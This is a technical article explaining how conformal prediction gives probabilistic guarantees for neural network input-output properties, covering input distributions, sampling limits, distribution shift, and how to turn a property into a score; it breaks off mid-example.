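# Verifying input-output properties of neural networks with conformal prediction

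## What neural network verification asks and what conformal prediction offers

Neural network verification means determining whether a trained neural network has a stated property on every input in a given set. A neural network is a function f that takes a vector of numbers x, such as the pixel values of an image, and passes it through a stack of layers to produce an output vector f(x). Unlike testing, which runs f on some inputs and checks the outputs, verification also covers the inputs nobody has tried. Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that uses a batch of sampled numbers to compute a bound that the next sampled number will satisfy with a chosen probability. Applying it to neural networks gives a weaker kind of verification, in which the property has to hold with high probability for a randomly drawn input. Checking this only requires the ability to run the network.

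### The universal question

An input-output property is a statement of the form "whenever the input lies in set X, the output lies in set Y". To verify it is to settle whether

for all x ∈ X: f(x) ∈ Y.

Some requirements on a network do not fit this form. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a classifier of animal pictures. Specifying which arrays of pixels show a dog is hopelessly difficult, and anyone who had such a specification would probably not need the network. It is easier to formalise robustness, the requirement that small changes to a picture should not change its label.

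For example, suppose a network labels a greyscale image of a handwritten digit as a 7. The image is 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1. X is the set of all images that differ from this one by at most 0.02 in each pixel. The network returns ten numbers, one per digit, and predicts the digit with the largest number, so Y is the set of output vectors whose entry for 7 exceeds the other nine. The property holds if the network labels every image in X as a 7. It can hold even if the network has misread the original digit, which might really be a 1.

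Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, splits such a question into one minimisation per rival label. For each digit i other than 7, the verifier finds the smallest value that f₇(x) − fᵢ(x) takes over X. If all nine minima are positive, the property holds. Everett allows a verifier to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", with "unsure" needed because exact minimisation is often infeasible.

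A verifier is sound if it never claims to have proven a false property. It is complete if it always reaches the right answer, given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unsure" is sound. A program that samples a million images from X and answers "yes" when no label changes is not sound, because it may miss an image that breaks the property. From here on, a deterministic verifier is one that either proves the property for every input in the set, finds a counterexample, or gives up.

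Exact answers are hard to get because the network contains nonlinear units. The most common kind, the ReLU, computes max(0, z). It is active and returns z when z is positive, and is otherwise inactive and returns 0. If we fix which units are active, the network becomes linear, and we can search for a violating input by solving linear programs, which takes polynomial time. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

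In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues proved several properties of networks of roughly that size, meant for use on board aircraft, with an algorithm that avoids most of the case splits. They also claimed to prove that the general problem is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in that proof, then showed that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with a single layer and a single output. They consider whether some valid input leads to an output in a specified set, while verification means showing that no valid input does. The digit classifier, for example, is robust if, for each of the nine rivals, no image in X leads to an output where that rival at least ties with 7. A fast algorithm for either problem would give a fast one for the other, and neither exists unless P = NP.

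This worst-case result does not stop verifiers from succeeding on many particular networks. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) repeats that the problem is NP-hard in general, but also describes rapid recent gains in the scale that verifiers can handle. Verifiers still face a trade-off, which Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe in their survey, *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*. Complete methods are limited in scale, while less computationally demanding sound methods over-approximate the network and are usually conservative. A conservative verifier will sometimes return "unsure" for a property that is true.

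### Split conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk and co-workers developed conformal prediction. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), Angelopoulos and Bates credit the method's central theorem to Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders. Shafer and Vovk set out the theory in *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007). The relevant version here is split conformal prediction, which reserves some data for calibration alone.

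Conformal prediction starts from a nonconformity score R, a number assigned to each observation that is larger when the observation is worse in whatever sense the user cares about. Suppose we have K known scores R₁, …, R_K, called the calibration scores, and have yet to observe one more, R₀. The aim is to compute a threshold C from the calibration scores such that R₀ ≤ C with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ, called the miscoverage, is the failure probability the user will tolerate.

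The method's one assumption is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the K + 1 scores leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a well-shuffled pack are too, even though each card changes the odds for the next, so independence is sufficient but stronger than necessary (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). Readings from a slowly drifting sensor are not exchangeable, because their order carries information. The rule for computing the score must also be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration samples. If the user tunes the rule on those samples, their scores are no longer exchangeable with the new observation's score.

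The recipe itself is short. Sort the calibration scores in increasing order, compute the rank

ℓ = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to the next whole number, and let C be the ℓ-th smallest score. If ℓ comes out as K + 1 there is no such score. The threshold is then infinite, and the bound is true but empty.

To prove this, we rank all K + 1 scores, including R₀, from smallest to largest, and assume for now that no two are equal. Exchangeability makes R₀ equally likely to occupy each of the K + 1 places, so it is among the lowest ℓ with probability ℓ/(K + 1), which is at least 1 − δ by the choice of ℓ. When R₀ is among the lowest ℓ, at most ℓ − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so the ℓ-th smallest calibration score, C, satisfies R₀ ≤ C.

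Ties between scores do not invalidate the coverage guarantee. *Temporal Conformal Prediction (TCP)* (2025) gives a version of the argument that attaches an independent random number to each score and uses it to order equal scores. The ranks are then distinct, so the counting argument still holds. Ties can only raise the coverage, because a new score equal to C counts as covered. When the joint distribution of the scores is continuous, the coverage exceeds 1 − δ by at most 1/(K + 1).

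The proof makes no assumptions about the shape of the distribution, the size of K or the quality of the score. With a poor score, the bound is still valid but may be too loose to be useful. The mathematics is neither recent nor deep. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) derives most of conformal prediction from a few basic facts about exchangeability and states that all its results are standard.

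A small case can be done by hand. Take K = 19 and δ = 0.05. Then (K + 1)(1 − δ) = 20 × 0.95 = 19, so ℓ = 19 and C is the largest of the nineteen calibration scores. For the digit classifier, let the score of an altered image be the largest rival output minus the output for 7:

R(x) = max over i ≠ 7 of fᵢ(x) − f₇(x).

This is negative as long as the label stays 7. An analyst draws nineteen altered images at random from X, runs the network on each and sorts the scores. Suppose they range from −6.3 to −1.4. The threshold is then C = −1.4, and the prediction for a twentieth image, drawn in the same way, is that the network's output for every other label will be at least 1.4 below its output for 7. The prediction can fail only if the twentieth score is the largest of the twenty, which has a one in twenty chance. With K = 18 the method gives no threshold at this δ, because 19 × 0.95 = 18.05 rounds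 up to 19 and there is no nineteenth score. With K = 39 the rank is 38, so the analyst can use the second-largest score.

The 0.95 is a marginal guarantee, meaning that the probability is over the random draw of both the nineteen calibration samples and the new input. An unlucky batch of nineteen can still produce a threshold that covers well under 95% of new images. Analysts who want protection against that can use a two-level guarantee, which requires more samples or a higher threshold.

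### Unknown labels and computable outputs

Unlike in the problem above, most users of conformal prediction want to bound something they cannot see. In the standard example from Angelopoulos and Bates, a classifier receives an image whose true class is unknown, and the user wants a set of classes that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. The score is one minus the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class, so computing it requires labelled images, perhaps 500 of them. For a new image, the method keeps every class whose score would be at or below the threshold. It might keep one class for an easy image and several for a hard one.

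Lindemann and colleagues include a robotics example of the same type. A robot must reach two locations that it knows only through noisy sensors. The score is the larger of the two sensor errors, so calibration requires runs in which the true locations were recorded. They repeated the experiment 500 times for each of three calibration sizes, K = 100, 500 and 1000, with a target coverage of 0.95. The new error fell below the threshold in 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% of the repetitions, respectively. The 94.7% result is below the target but consistent with the theorem, because chance alone moves a percentage based on 500 repetitions by about one point.

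In verification, the bounded quantity is the network's own output or a number computed from it. Anyone with access to the network can compute R(x) exactly for a given altered image, so the calibration set needs no labels. The only uncertainty is about which input will come next. The analyst writes a sampler, draws K inputs and runs the network once on each (a forward pass). Draws from the same sampler are exchangeable by construction, whereas users of real-world data can only assume exchangeability. The theorem does not guarantee that the inputs met in use will resemble those draws.

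A bound is useful even for a quantity that anyone can compute, because checking each output as it appears can catch a violation only after it has occurred. Someone using a verifier wants to know beforehand whether to rely on the network at all.

Some properties do require labels. If the property is that a predicted position lies within some distance of the true position, the score depends on the true position, so calibration again needs recorded pairs of inputs and correct answers. Lindemann and colleagues treat this as a small modification of the same scheme.

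### The probabilistic question

The formulation that connects conformal prediction to verification also comes from their survey. It needs one new ingredient, an input distribution D over the set X, from which the analyst draws both the calibration inputs and the new input. The two forms of the problem are then:

- universal: for all x ∈ X, f(x) ∈ Y
- probabilistic: for x drawn from D, f(x) ∈ Y with probability at least 1 − δ

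The conformal test for the second question uses a score that is negative only when the output lies in Y. It computes C and returns "yes" if C < 0.

The probabilistic statement drops the phrase "for all", so it makes no claim about any particular input. At δ = 0.05 it can be true of the digit classifier even if one random alteration in twenty changes the label. If D spreads its probability continuously over X, a single failing image has probability zero, so the universal form can be false even when the probabilistic form is true for every positive δ. This matters more when the inputs come from an attacker, who might search for that image and find it, than when they come from random sensor noise, which will essentially never produce it.

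The test also loses soundness in the strict sense. Lindemann and colleagues acknowledge this and use the term "probabilistically sound" instead. The marginal guarantee is that the probability of the test returning "yes" and the new input then violating the property is at most δ. Suppose that one alteration in ten changes the digit's label, so that the probabilistic property at δ = 0.05 is false. The test with K = 19 still returns "yes" whenever all nineteen samples keep the label, which happens with probability 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.5%. The guarantee holds, because the probability of a "yes" followed by a violation is only a tenth of this, about 1.35%. But a single "yes" does not establish that the violation rate is below 5%.

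In return, the test does not use the network's weights or architecture. The number of samples depends on δ but not on the network, so a larger network adds computation only by making each forward pass slower. The test also does not have to examine the patterns of active units that make exact methods infeasible.

Before conformal methods were applied to neural network verification, *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (2019) considered the probabilistic question alongside the worst-case one. It estimated the probability that the output lands in a safe region when random noise perturbs the input. Its method assumes the mean and covariance of the noise are known and solves an optimisation problem. The conformal version does neither and requires a sampler instead.

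## Choosing the input distribution the guarantee refers to

A conformal guarantee applies to a network under a specific input distribution D. Under a different D, the same network can fail a property it passed before. Lindemann and colleagues therefore advise checking whether D arises naturally from the problem or was constructed by the verifier. The calculation is the same in both cases, but the resulting probability means something different.

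### Natural and constructed distributions

A natural distribution describes how inputs arise in practice, such as sensor noise or the images a delivery robot encounters. If the calibration inputs come from that process, δ bounds a failure rate in operation, which an operator can compare with the failure rate of the brakes or the battery. The analyst does not need a formula for D, because recorded inputs serve as samples. But someone has to argue that future inputs will come from the same process, and this can be false even when people try to reproduce the process carefully. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) cites new test sets that other researchers built for two standard image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original procedure. Accuracy fell from the published figures by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and by more than 11% on ImageNet.

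The property specifies a set X of inputs, such as all images within 0.02 per pixel of a given image, but not how likely each input is. The verifier therefore has to construct a distribution to sample from, usually the uniform distribution over X, under which the probability of a violation is the fraction of X's volume that violating inputs fill. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses samples to guarantee, with a chosen confidence, that its estimated bounds are correct for at least a chosen fraction of the points in the perturbation set X. This limits how much of X the violating inputs can fill, but it does not give a success rate in operation, because cameras do not sample images uniformly from X.

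Even a uniform distribution depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose the property concerns images whose brightness is scaled by a factor between ¼ and 4, and the network fails whenever the factor is below ½. If the verifier samples the factor uniformly, 6.7% of the draws fail. If the verifier instead samples its logarithm uniformly, which treats halving and doubling alike, 25% fail, although the network, the set X and the failing inputs are the same.

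Many distributions in the literature mix the two kinds. In one example, the survey by Lindemann and colleagues checks a network that predicts where a robot will be ten time steps ahead. The starting position is uniform on a unit square, the heading is normal with standard deviation 0.1, and the velocity follows a truncated normal distribution. The network passes at δ = 0.05, and the average bound improves from −0.51 with 100 calibration samples to −0.81 with 1,000. The example doesn't base these distributions on a particular robot. For a real robot, someone would have to measure the spread of its headings before treating 5% as its failure rate.

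A guarantee over a constructed distribution is easily misdescribed as a guarantee against attackers. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, verify segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. They perturb an image by adding noise patterns with coefficients from a box, call the results adversarial examples, and define a pixel as robust if its label stays the same for every choice of coefficients. But their certificate covers coefficients drawn at random from an assumed distribution, whereas a real adversary would choose them. Randomized smoothing avoids this mismatch because the deployed classifier itself adds the noise and so fixes its distribution.

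### The sum of 784 inputs

In high dimension the choice of D can decide the result. Take a network with 784 inputs, as many as the digit classifier has pixels, that simply adds them up:

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₇₈₄, with each xᵢ in [−1, 1].

The largest possible output is 784, when every input equals 1. Let D be the distribution under which the inputs are independent and uniform on [−1, 1]. Each input has mean 0 and variance 1/3, so their sum f(x) has mean 0 and standard deviation √(784/3) ≈ 16.2. A sum of so many independent terms is close to normal, and a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 3.72 standard deviations about once in 10,000 draws. With f(x) as the score, the bound at δ = 0.0001 is about 60, although an attacker who chooses the input can reach 784.

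More samples barely raise the bound, which reaches only about 97 at δ = 10⁻⁹. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent variables, the probability of reaching even half the maximum is below 10⁻⁴².

The gap arises because random inputs partly cancel, whereas the attacker gives them all the same sign. For a weighted sum with weights wᵢ, the attacker reaches Σ|wᵢ|, while the standard deviation is √(Σwᵢ²/3). These are of similar size if only one input has a nonzero weight, and their ratio grows as more inputs contribute. For the plain sum of n inputs, the maximum grows like n and the bound like √n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, for which the bound at δ = 0.0001 would be about 833, or 0.6% of the maximum. The same calculation applies to real ReLU networks when X is small enough that the pattern of active units stays fixed, because the network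 then computes a single linear function on X.

The verifier could pick a different D on the same box:

| How D draws the 784 inputs | Bound at δ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|
| Independently, uniform on [−1, 1] | about 60 |
| Independently, −1 or 1 with equal chance | about 104 |
| Half the time as in the first row, half the time one uniform value copied to all inputs | about 783.7 |

Lindemann and colleagues ask for a distribution with support over the input set, which roughly means that samples can land in every part of that set. The distributions in the first and third rows both satisfy this, yet their bounds differ by a factor of 13. The third distribution comes close to the true maximum only because its designer already knew which direction increases the sum.

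### Missing little probability and missing little space

The reachable set of the sum is the interval from −784 to 784. The interval from −60 to 60 misses only about 0.0002 of the probability under independent uniform sampling, but it covers less than 8% of the length. The Hausdorff distance between the two intervals, a standard measure of the geometric error, is 724. It is the furthest that any point of either set lies from the other set. Such a gap can occur with only two inputs when the violating region is small.

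Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, worked out how many samples it takes to make the Hausdorff distance small. They study dynamical systems, in which a state x moves according to ẋ = F(x). The system starts somewhere in an initial set S₀ with n dimensions and runs for a time T. Their reachable set is the set of all endpoints, and the task is to recover it to within a distance r from sampled endpoints. They make three assumptions:

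- F is Lipschitz with constant L, which means that two trajectories can separate by at most a factor e^{LT} by time T.
- S₀ has the volume of a ball of radius R and no thin spikes or sharp corners. Formally, its complement has "reach" at least r₀, so a ball of radius r₀ fits inside S₀ against every point of the boundary.
- The sampling density is everywhere at least ρ times the uniform density on S₀.

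Together these ensure that every neighbourhood of radius r in the reachable set has at least a minimum probability, so a set that misses less than that minimum must contain part of every such neighbourhood.

The density condition matters even in two dimensions. Liu and colleagues sampled starting points from a disk of radius 1 using three distributions with the same support. One was uniform, and the other two had densities proportional to the second and fourth powers of the distance to the edge, so they fell to zero there. After a million samples, one estimator's average Hausdorff error was 0.007 for the uniform distribution, 0.06 for the second power and 0.18 for the fourth.

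Their upper bound says how many samples suffice. Write β for the allowed probability of an unlucky batch. If

N ≥ (4ⁿ/ρ) · (e^{LT}R/r)ⁿ · [n ln(8e^{LT}R/r) + ln(1/β)],

then with probability at least 1 − β every point of the reachable set lies within r of the estimate, provided the estimate contains all the sampled endpoints. The proof covers the reachable set with small balls and shows that each ball catches at least one sample. This controls the error in one direction only. The estimate may also extend beyond the reachable set, by an amount that depends on how it fills the space between samples.

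The lower bound shows that the exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case. For small enough r, if

N < ½ · (e^{LT}R/2r)ⁿ · ln(1/2β),

then every estimator that works from independently sampled endpoints errs by more than r, with probability above β, on some system satisfying the assumptions. To prove this, Liu and colleagues build two initial sets that are balls of equal size, each with a small hole in a different place. The dynamics stretch the holes until the two reachable sets differ by more than 2r. No estimator can tell the systems apart until a sample lands where one of them has its hole, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially with n.

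If the dynamics barely stretch distances, so that e^{LT} ≈ 1, then with r = R/10 and β = 0.05 the lower bound is about 11 million samples for n = 10 and about 110 trillion for n = 20. Liu and colleagues describe their two bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors, which is true of the dependence on r for a fixed n, but the constants also grow exponentially with n. For n = 10 with uniform sampling, the upper bound is more than 40 billion times the lower one.

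They also caution that the lower bound is a worst case. A particular system may need far fewer samples, depending on the probability of its least likely neighbourhood. The sum of 784 inputs is not such a system, because under independent uniform sampling an output within 10% of the maximum has probability below 10⁻⁶⁷⁹.

### What carries over to a single network

A network has no time variable, but the proof of the upper bound uses the dynamics only through the stretching factor e^{LT}. We can replace this factor with a Lipschitz constant of the network, which bounds the ratio of the distance between two outputs to the distance between their inputs. The dimension n is then the number of inputs. The set X is usually a box, whose corners violate the assumption about reach, but the proof needs this assumption mainly to ensure that any small ball centered at a point of S₀ has at least a fraction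 2⁻ⁿ of its volume inside S₀. A box also has this property, so the upper bound still holds, although the sample size it gives is far too large to be practical for images.

The lower bound does not transfer directly, because its difficulty comes from an unknown initial set, and a verifier knows X. A simple function nevertheless shows that a network can be just as hard to sample:

g(x) = max(0, 1 − 2 · maxᵢ |xᵢ|), for x in [−1, 1]⁷⁸⁴.

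A small ReLU network can compute g exactly. It outputs 1 at the origin and 0 unless all 784 inputs lie strictly between −½ and ½. A uniform sample lands in that region with probability 2⁻⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻²³⁶, so the network would almost certainly output 0 on every sample in any test of feasible size.

An attacker can also explore X adaptively instead of drawing inputs independently. Following the gradient finds the maximum of the sum immediately, since the gradient points towards the corner where every input is 1. The same search makes no progress on g, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere in the box. How much adaptive search helps therefore depends on the function, and the lower bound of Liu and colleagues does not cover adaptive search.

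They tested it on simulated robot arms with two, three and four links, whose states have four, six and eight dimensions. Their adversarial sampler, a heuristic by Lew and Pavone, uses gradient steps to move starting points so that the endpoints land far from those already found. Every simulated trajectory counted towards the sample budget. At 3,000 samples, the Hausdorff error was 39%, 36% and 31% lower with the adversarial sampler than with uniform sampling for the three arms, respectively. With only three samples, its error was slightly higher on the two larger arms, possibly because it concentrated on a few extreme directions.

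Liu and colleagues also fitted the rate at which the error fell as the number of samples grew. By their fits, halving the error under uniform sampling takes about 12 times as many samples for the two-link arm and 65 times as many for the four-link arm. With adversarial sampling, the factors are about 7 and 23. The paper's abstract describes this as an improvement in constants but not in scaling, which slightly understates the benefit, because the fitted rates also improved. The error still fell more slowly in higher dimensions, though three arms are weak evidence for extrapolating to 784 inputs.

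### When the inputs in use follow another distribution

The guarantee no longer applies if calibration inputs come from D but inputs in use come from a different distribution D′, and coverage can fall noticeably even under mild shifts. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, measured this effect on a dataset of 1,503 sound recordings from aircraft wing sections. With a target of 90%, average coverage over 5,000 random splits was 90.2% on ordinary test data but 82.2% on test data resampled to favour some input values over others.

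Suppose 90% of the calibration images show daytime scenes and 10% show night scenes, while in use the split is even. If the score exceeds the threshold on 5% of the calibration distribution, and always at night, then it exceeds the threshold on half of all night images, and the failure rate in use is 25%. If no input is more than W times as likely under D′ as under D, the failure probability grows by at most a factor of W. Here W = 5, because night images are five times as common in use as in calibration.

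A network that steers a vehicle influences what its own camera sees next, so its input distribution depends on its own behavior. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) addresses this dependence for sets meant to contain a system's future trajectory. Its guarantee refers to a distribution that depends on both the starting states and the policy that collected the data, so a different controller brings a different distribution. Any trajectory whose score is at or below the threshold still lies in the computed sets, whichever controller produced it, as long as the control inputs stay within their allowed range. However, the proportion of trajectories that meet the threshold may change.

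If the analyst can sample from D′, the simplest solution is to recalibrate, which takes K more runs of the network. Otherwise, there are two well-developed methods. One assumes a limit on the size of the shift, and the other requires the ratio between the two distributions.

#### A tightened quantile for a bounded shift

Cauchois and colleagues measure the shift with an f-divergence. Let the likelihood ratio w(x) be how many times as likely x is under D′ as under D. An f-divergence is the average of f(w(x)) over D, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The divergence is zero when D and D′ are the same. The analyst assumes that it is at most some number η.

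Cauchois and colleagues show that the worst threshold over all such shifts is an ordinary quantile of the original scores, at a higher level. To find the level, consider a threshold that covers a fraction b of D. The lowest coverage it can have after the shift is

g(b) = the smallest z in [0, 1] such that b·f(z/b) + (1 − b)·f((1 − z)/(1 − b)) ≤ η.

The analyst solves g(b) = 1 − δ for b with a simple numerical search and calibrates at level b instead of 1 − δ. This level depends on f, η and δ but not on D. Applying a fixed function to the inputs cannot increase an f-divergence, so a limit on the shift in the inputs also limits the shift in the scores.

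The arithmetic is easiest for total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ assign to any event. This divergence falls outside the class that Cauchois and colleagues treat, but it hardly needs a theorem: if no event changes its probability by more than η, coverage drops by at most η. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) and *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) both give the corresponding formula, g(b) = max(0, b − η). The rank becomes

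ℓ = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ + η)⌉.

At δ = 0.05, a finite threshold requires at least 19 samples if η = 0, 33 if η = 0.02, and 99 if η = 0.04. If η is 0.05 or more, the threshold is infinite for every sample size. For the sum of 784 inputs, where δ = 0.0001, a total variation of 0.0001 is enough to make the threshold infinite.

The method fails more gradually with other divergences. For the χ² divergence, with f(t) = ½(t − 1)², the required level stays below 1 for every finite η, so enough samples always give a finite threshold. At δ = 0.05, this requires 115 samples for η = 0.1 and 838 for η = 1. The threshold can still be so far out in the tail that no property passes.

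Justifying η is harder. Cauchois and colleagues propose estimating it from data, using a method they call well motivated but heuristic. A limit on the shift in the inputs is especially conservative in high dimension. Let D′ draw each of the 784 inputs from [−0.99, 1.01] instead of [−1, 1]. The total variation between D and D′ is 0.98, which is too large to give a useful bound. Yet the mean of the sum changes by only 7.84, about half a standard deviation, and a threshold with 95% coverage under D would still have nearly 88% under D′. Measuring the shift in the scores instead gives a total variation of about 0.19, which is smaller but still too large for δ = 0.05.

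For a shift like this, limiting how far the scores move makes more sense. *When Environments Shift* (2026) describes a version of robust conformal prediction based on the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which allows most scores to move a little and a small fraction to move by any amount. In the example, adding 7.84 to the threshold restores the original coverage.

*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) also objects that the f-divergence repair guards against the worst joint change in inputs and labels without distinguishing the two. The distinction matters for properties that involve a correct answer. When the score depends on x alone, only the input distribution can shift.

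#### Weighting by a known likelihood ratio

An analyst who knows the ratio w(x) does not need to prepare for the worst case. Tibshirani and colleagues weight each calibration score in proportion to w(xᵢ), so that the weighted scores resemble a sample from D′. They also give the new input x a weight, which they place at infinity because its score is unknown. The threshold is the smallest C for which the calibration scores at or below C carry at least 1 − δ of the total weight. Knowing w up to a constant factor is enough because the factor cancels. In the aircraft wing experiment, weighting brought coverage under shift back up from 82.2% to 90.8%.

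The method assumes that only the input distribution changes, while the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed. This assumption holds automatically for properties that don't involve labels.

The threshold is infinite whenever the new input's share of the weight exceeds δ:

w(x) / (w(x₁) + … + w(x_K) + w(x)) > δ.

Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate weighting with two groups whose frequencies change, like the day and night images above. In the day and night example, the weights are 5/9 for day and 5 for night. Suppose δ = 0.05 and the calibration set has 17 day images and two night images. A new day image has about 2.8% of the total weight, which is below δ, so its threshold is finite. A new night image has about 20%, which is above δ, so it has no finite threshold. Night images also get a finite threshold once there are around 95 calibration images in total.

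The threshold's dependence on x is awkward for verification, which aims to establish the guarantee before any input arrives. Since a larger w(x) can only raise the threshold, the analyst can use the maximum of w to get one threshold for all inputs. If w has no upper bound, no such finite threshold exists.

Weighting also fails if D′ produces inputs that D never does. If D′ has range [−0.99, 1.01] and D has range [−1, 1], w is undefined on most of the inputs from D′. Even when w exists, uneven weights reduce the effective sample size, which Tibshirani and colleagues estimate with the rule of thumb (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ². *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that coverage then varies more from one calibration batch to the next. The reduction can be extreme in high dimension. If D′ narrows each of the 784 ranges by just 1%, to [−0.99, 0.99], only one sample in about 2,640 from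 D keeps a nonzero weight, which leaves about four samples from a batch of 10,000.

In that example the analyst could draw new samples from the narrower box. Weighting is more useful when each calibration input comes from an expensive physical trial or has to be labelled by hand. In such cases the analyst usually has to estimate w from unlabelled data, which makes the guarantee approximate.

Neither repair makes a conformal bound hold against an attacker. If an attacker always submits the same chosen input, the input distribution is concentrated at a single point. Its total variation distance from any continuous D is 1, and w does not exist.

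### Choosing and reporting D

The choice of distribution should depend on how inputs will arise in use. If a random process generates them, the calibration samples should come from that process under the network's operating conditions. If an opponent chooses them, a conformal bound is unsuitable for certification, and a deterministic verifier is preferable wherever it can handle the network. If nobody knows how inputs will arise, uniform sampling is a reasonable default, and the result should then be interpreted as a statement about the fraction of the input set's volume on which the property holds.

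A mixture of input distributions can cover several conditions with one calibration. Suppose 90% of the samples come from recorded operation and 10% from a stress test such as heavy fog. A failure probability of at most δ for the mixture implies at most 10δ for the foggy inputs, because they make up a tenth of the draws. The analyst would therefore calibrate the mixture at δ = 0.001 to guarantee a failure probability of at most 1% in fog. A separate calibration for each condition is simpler if enough samples are available.

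The analyst has to fix D before looking at the calibration scores. Trying five distributions and reporting the one that passed invalidates the guarantee in the same way as tuning the score on the calibration samples. The analyst should also run a gradient attack on the same property and report C alongside the worst score the attack finds. For the sum, a reader who sees a C of 60 beside an attack score of 784 will not mistake the bound for a maximum.

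A report should describe the sampler precisely enough for someone else to implement it. "Random perturbations of size 0.02" is too vague because it doesn't specify whether the pixels vary independently or what happens when a perturbed value falls below 0. The second detail matters for images of handwritten digits, where most pixels are black and have value 0. If the sampler adds uniform noise between -0.02 and 0.02 and clips negative values to 0, half of the draws for a black pixel are exactly 0, whereas almost none are if it draws uniformly from the allowed range of 0 to 0.02. For recorded data, the report should state where and when the data were recorded, which inputs were discarded, and which version of the network was in control at the time.

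## Turning a property into a score

Verification tools usually take a property as a pair of yes-or-no conditions, one on the input and one on the output, as in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026). In the conformal version, the distribution D replaces the input condition. The output condition has to become a numerical score because the method sorts these scores.

### The general recipe

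Lindemann and colleagues start from a real-valued function ρ of the output, here called the margin, for which

ρ(f(x)) > 0 implies f(x) ∈ Y.

The score is R(x) = −ρ(f(x)), which is negative only for outputs in Y, as the conformal test requires.

The implication only has to hold in one direction. Suppose the digit classifier converts its ten outputs into probabilities that sum to 1. If the probability of 7 exceeds 0.5, no other digit can be more probable, so "probability of 7 minus 0.5" is a valid margin. But with ten classes, 7 can be the most probable digit at only 0.3, and this margin would wrongly count that image as a failure. A function whose sign shows both when the property holds and when it fails is better. The constructions below for sets, labels and logical formulas provide such functions, although a score of exactly zero may not settle whether the property holds.

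### Output in a given set

If Y is an explicit region of the output space, the natural score is the signed distance from the output to Y. The signed distance is the distance to the nearest point of Y if the output is outside Y, and minus the distance to the nearest point outside Y if the output is inside. For example, if a network outputs a steering angle and Y is the interval from −10° to 10°, an output of 12° scores 2 and an output of 7° scores −3.

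The signed distance can be hard to compute when Y has a complicated shape. Even for an ellipse it requires solving an equation numerically. Lindemann and colleagues point out that many sets come with a function h such that Y contains exactly the outputs z with h(z) ≤ 0. The analyst can then use

R(x) = h(f(x)).

For an ellipse with half-axes 3 and 2, h(z) = (z₁/3)² + (z₂/2)² − 1. This function has the same sign as the signed distance, but its magnitude is not a distance, so it is harder to interpret.

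### Unchanged class label

The digit classifier's score carries over to any classifier, with c as the label of the original image:

R(x) = max over i ≠ c of fᵢ(x) − f_c(x).

The fᵢ are the network's raw outputs, or logits. The score is negative exactly when every other logit is below the logit for class c. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016) expresses the same condition as linear relations joined by "and" and "or". Its constraints also have to describe the network's layers, because an optimiser searches over inputs. A conformal test computes the outputs first, so it only needs to evaluate the final comparison.

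As long as the label stays c, this score is the signed distance to Y multiplied by √2. If the output for c is 1.4 above the next highest, moving both outputs 0.7 towards each other gives the nearest tie, at a distance of 0.7 × √2 ≈ 0.99.

*Uncertainty Guarantees on Automated Precision Weeding using Conformal Prediction* (2025) lists the margin score among several standard scores for classifiers. It makes the same comparison with probabilities instead of logits. Softmax, the usual function for converting logits to probabilities, preserves the order of the classes, so the sign doesn't change, but it compresses large leads. With two classes, a logit lead of 5 becomes a probability lead of 0.987, and a logit lead of 10 becomes 0.9999. Logits are therefore better for judging how secure the label is.

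### Logical combinations

Many requirements combine several conditions. *Precision on Demand* (2024) gives rules for building the margin of a compound statement from the margins of its parts, and Lindemann and colleagues use essentially the same ones:

| Statement about the output z | Margin ρ |
|---|---|
| p(z) > c | p(z) − c |
| not A | −ρ_A |
| A and B | min(ρ_A, ρ_B) |
| A or B | max(ρ_A, ρ_B) |
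| if A then B | max(−ρ_A, ρ_B) |

The last row follows from the others, since "if A then B" means "not A, or B". Because the score is minus the margin, "and" takes the larger of two scores and "or" takes the smaller. The label score above uses "and" to combine nine comparisons, one for each rival digit.

These rules come from signal temporal logic, a language for requirements on quantities that change over time. *Distilling Formal Logic into Neural Spaces* (2026) describes two ways to evaluate such a requirement, one that returns true or false and one that returns a margin. For a network that predicts a path of ten positions, "the path reaches the goal at some point" is an "or" over the positions, so its margin is the largest of the ten margins. "The path always avoids the wall" is an "and", so its margin is the smallest of the ten.

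Lindemann and colleagues illustrate the rules with two outputs that must exclude each other, as the brake and accelerator commands of a car might. They write the requirement as

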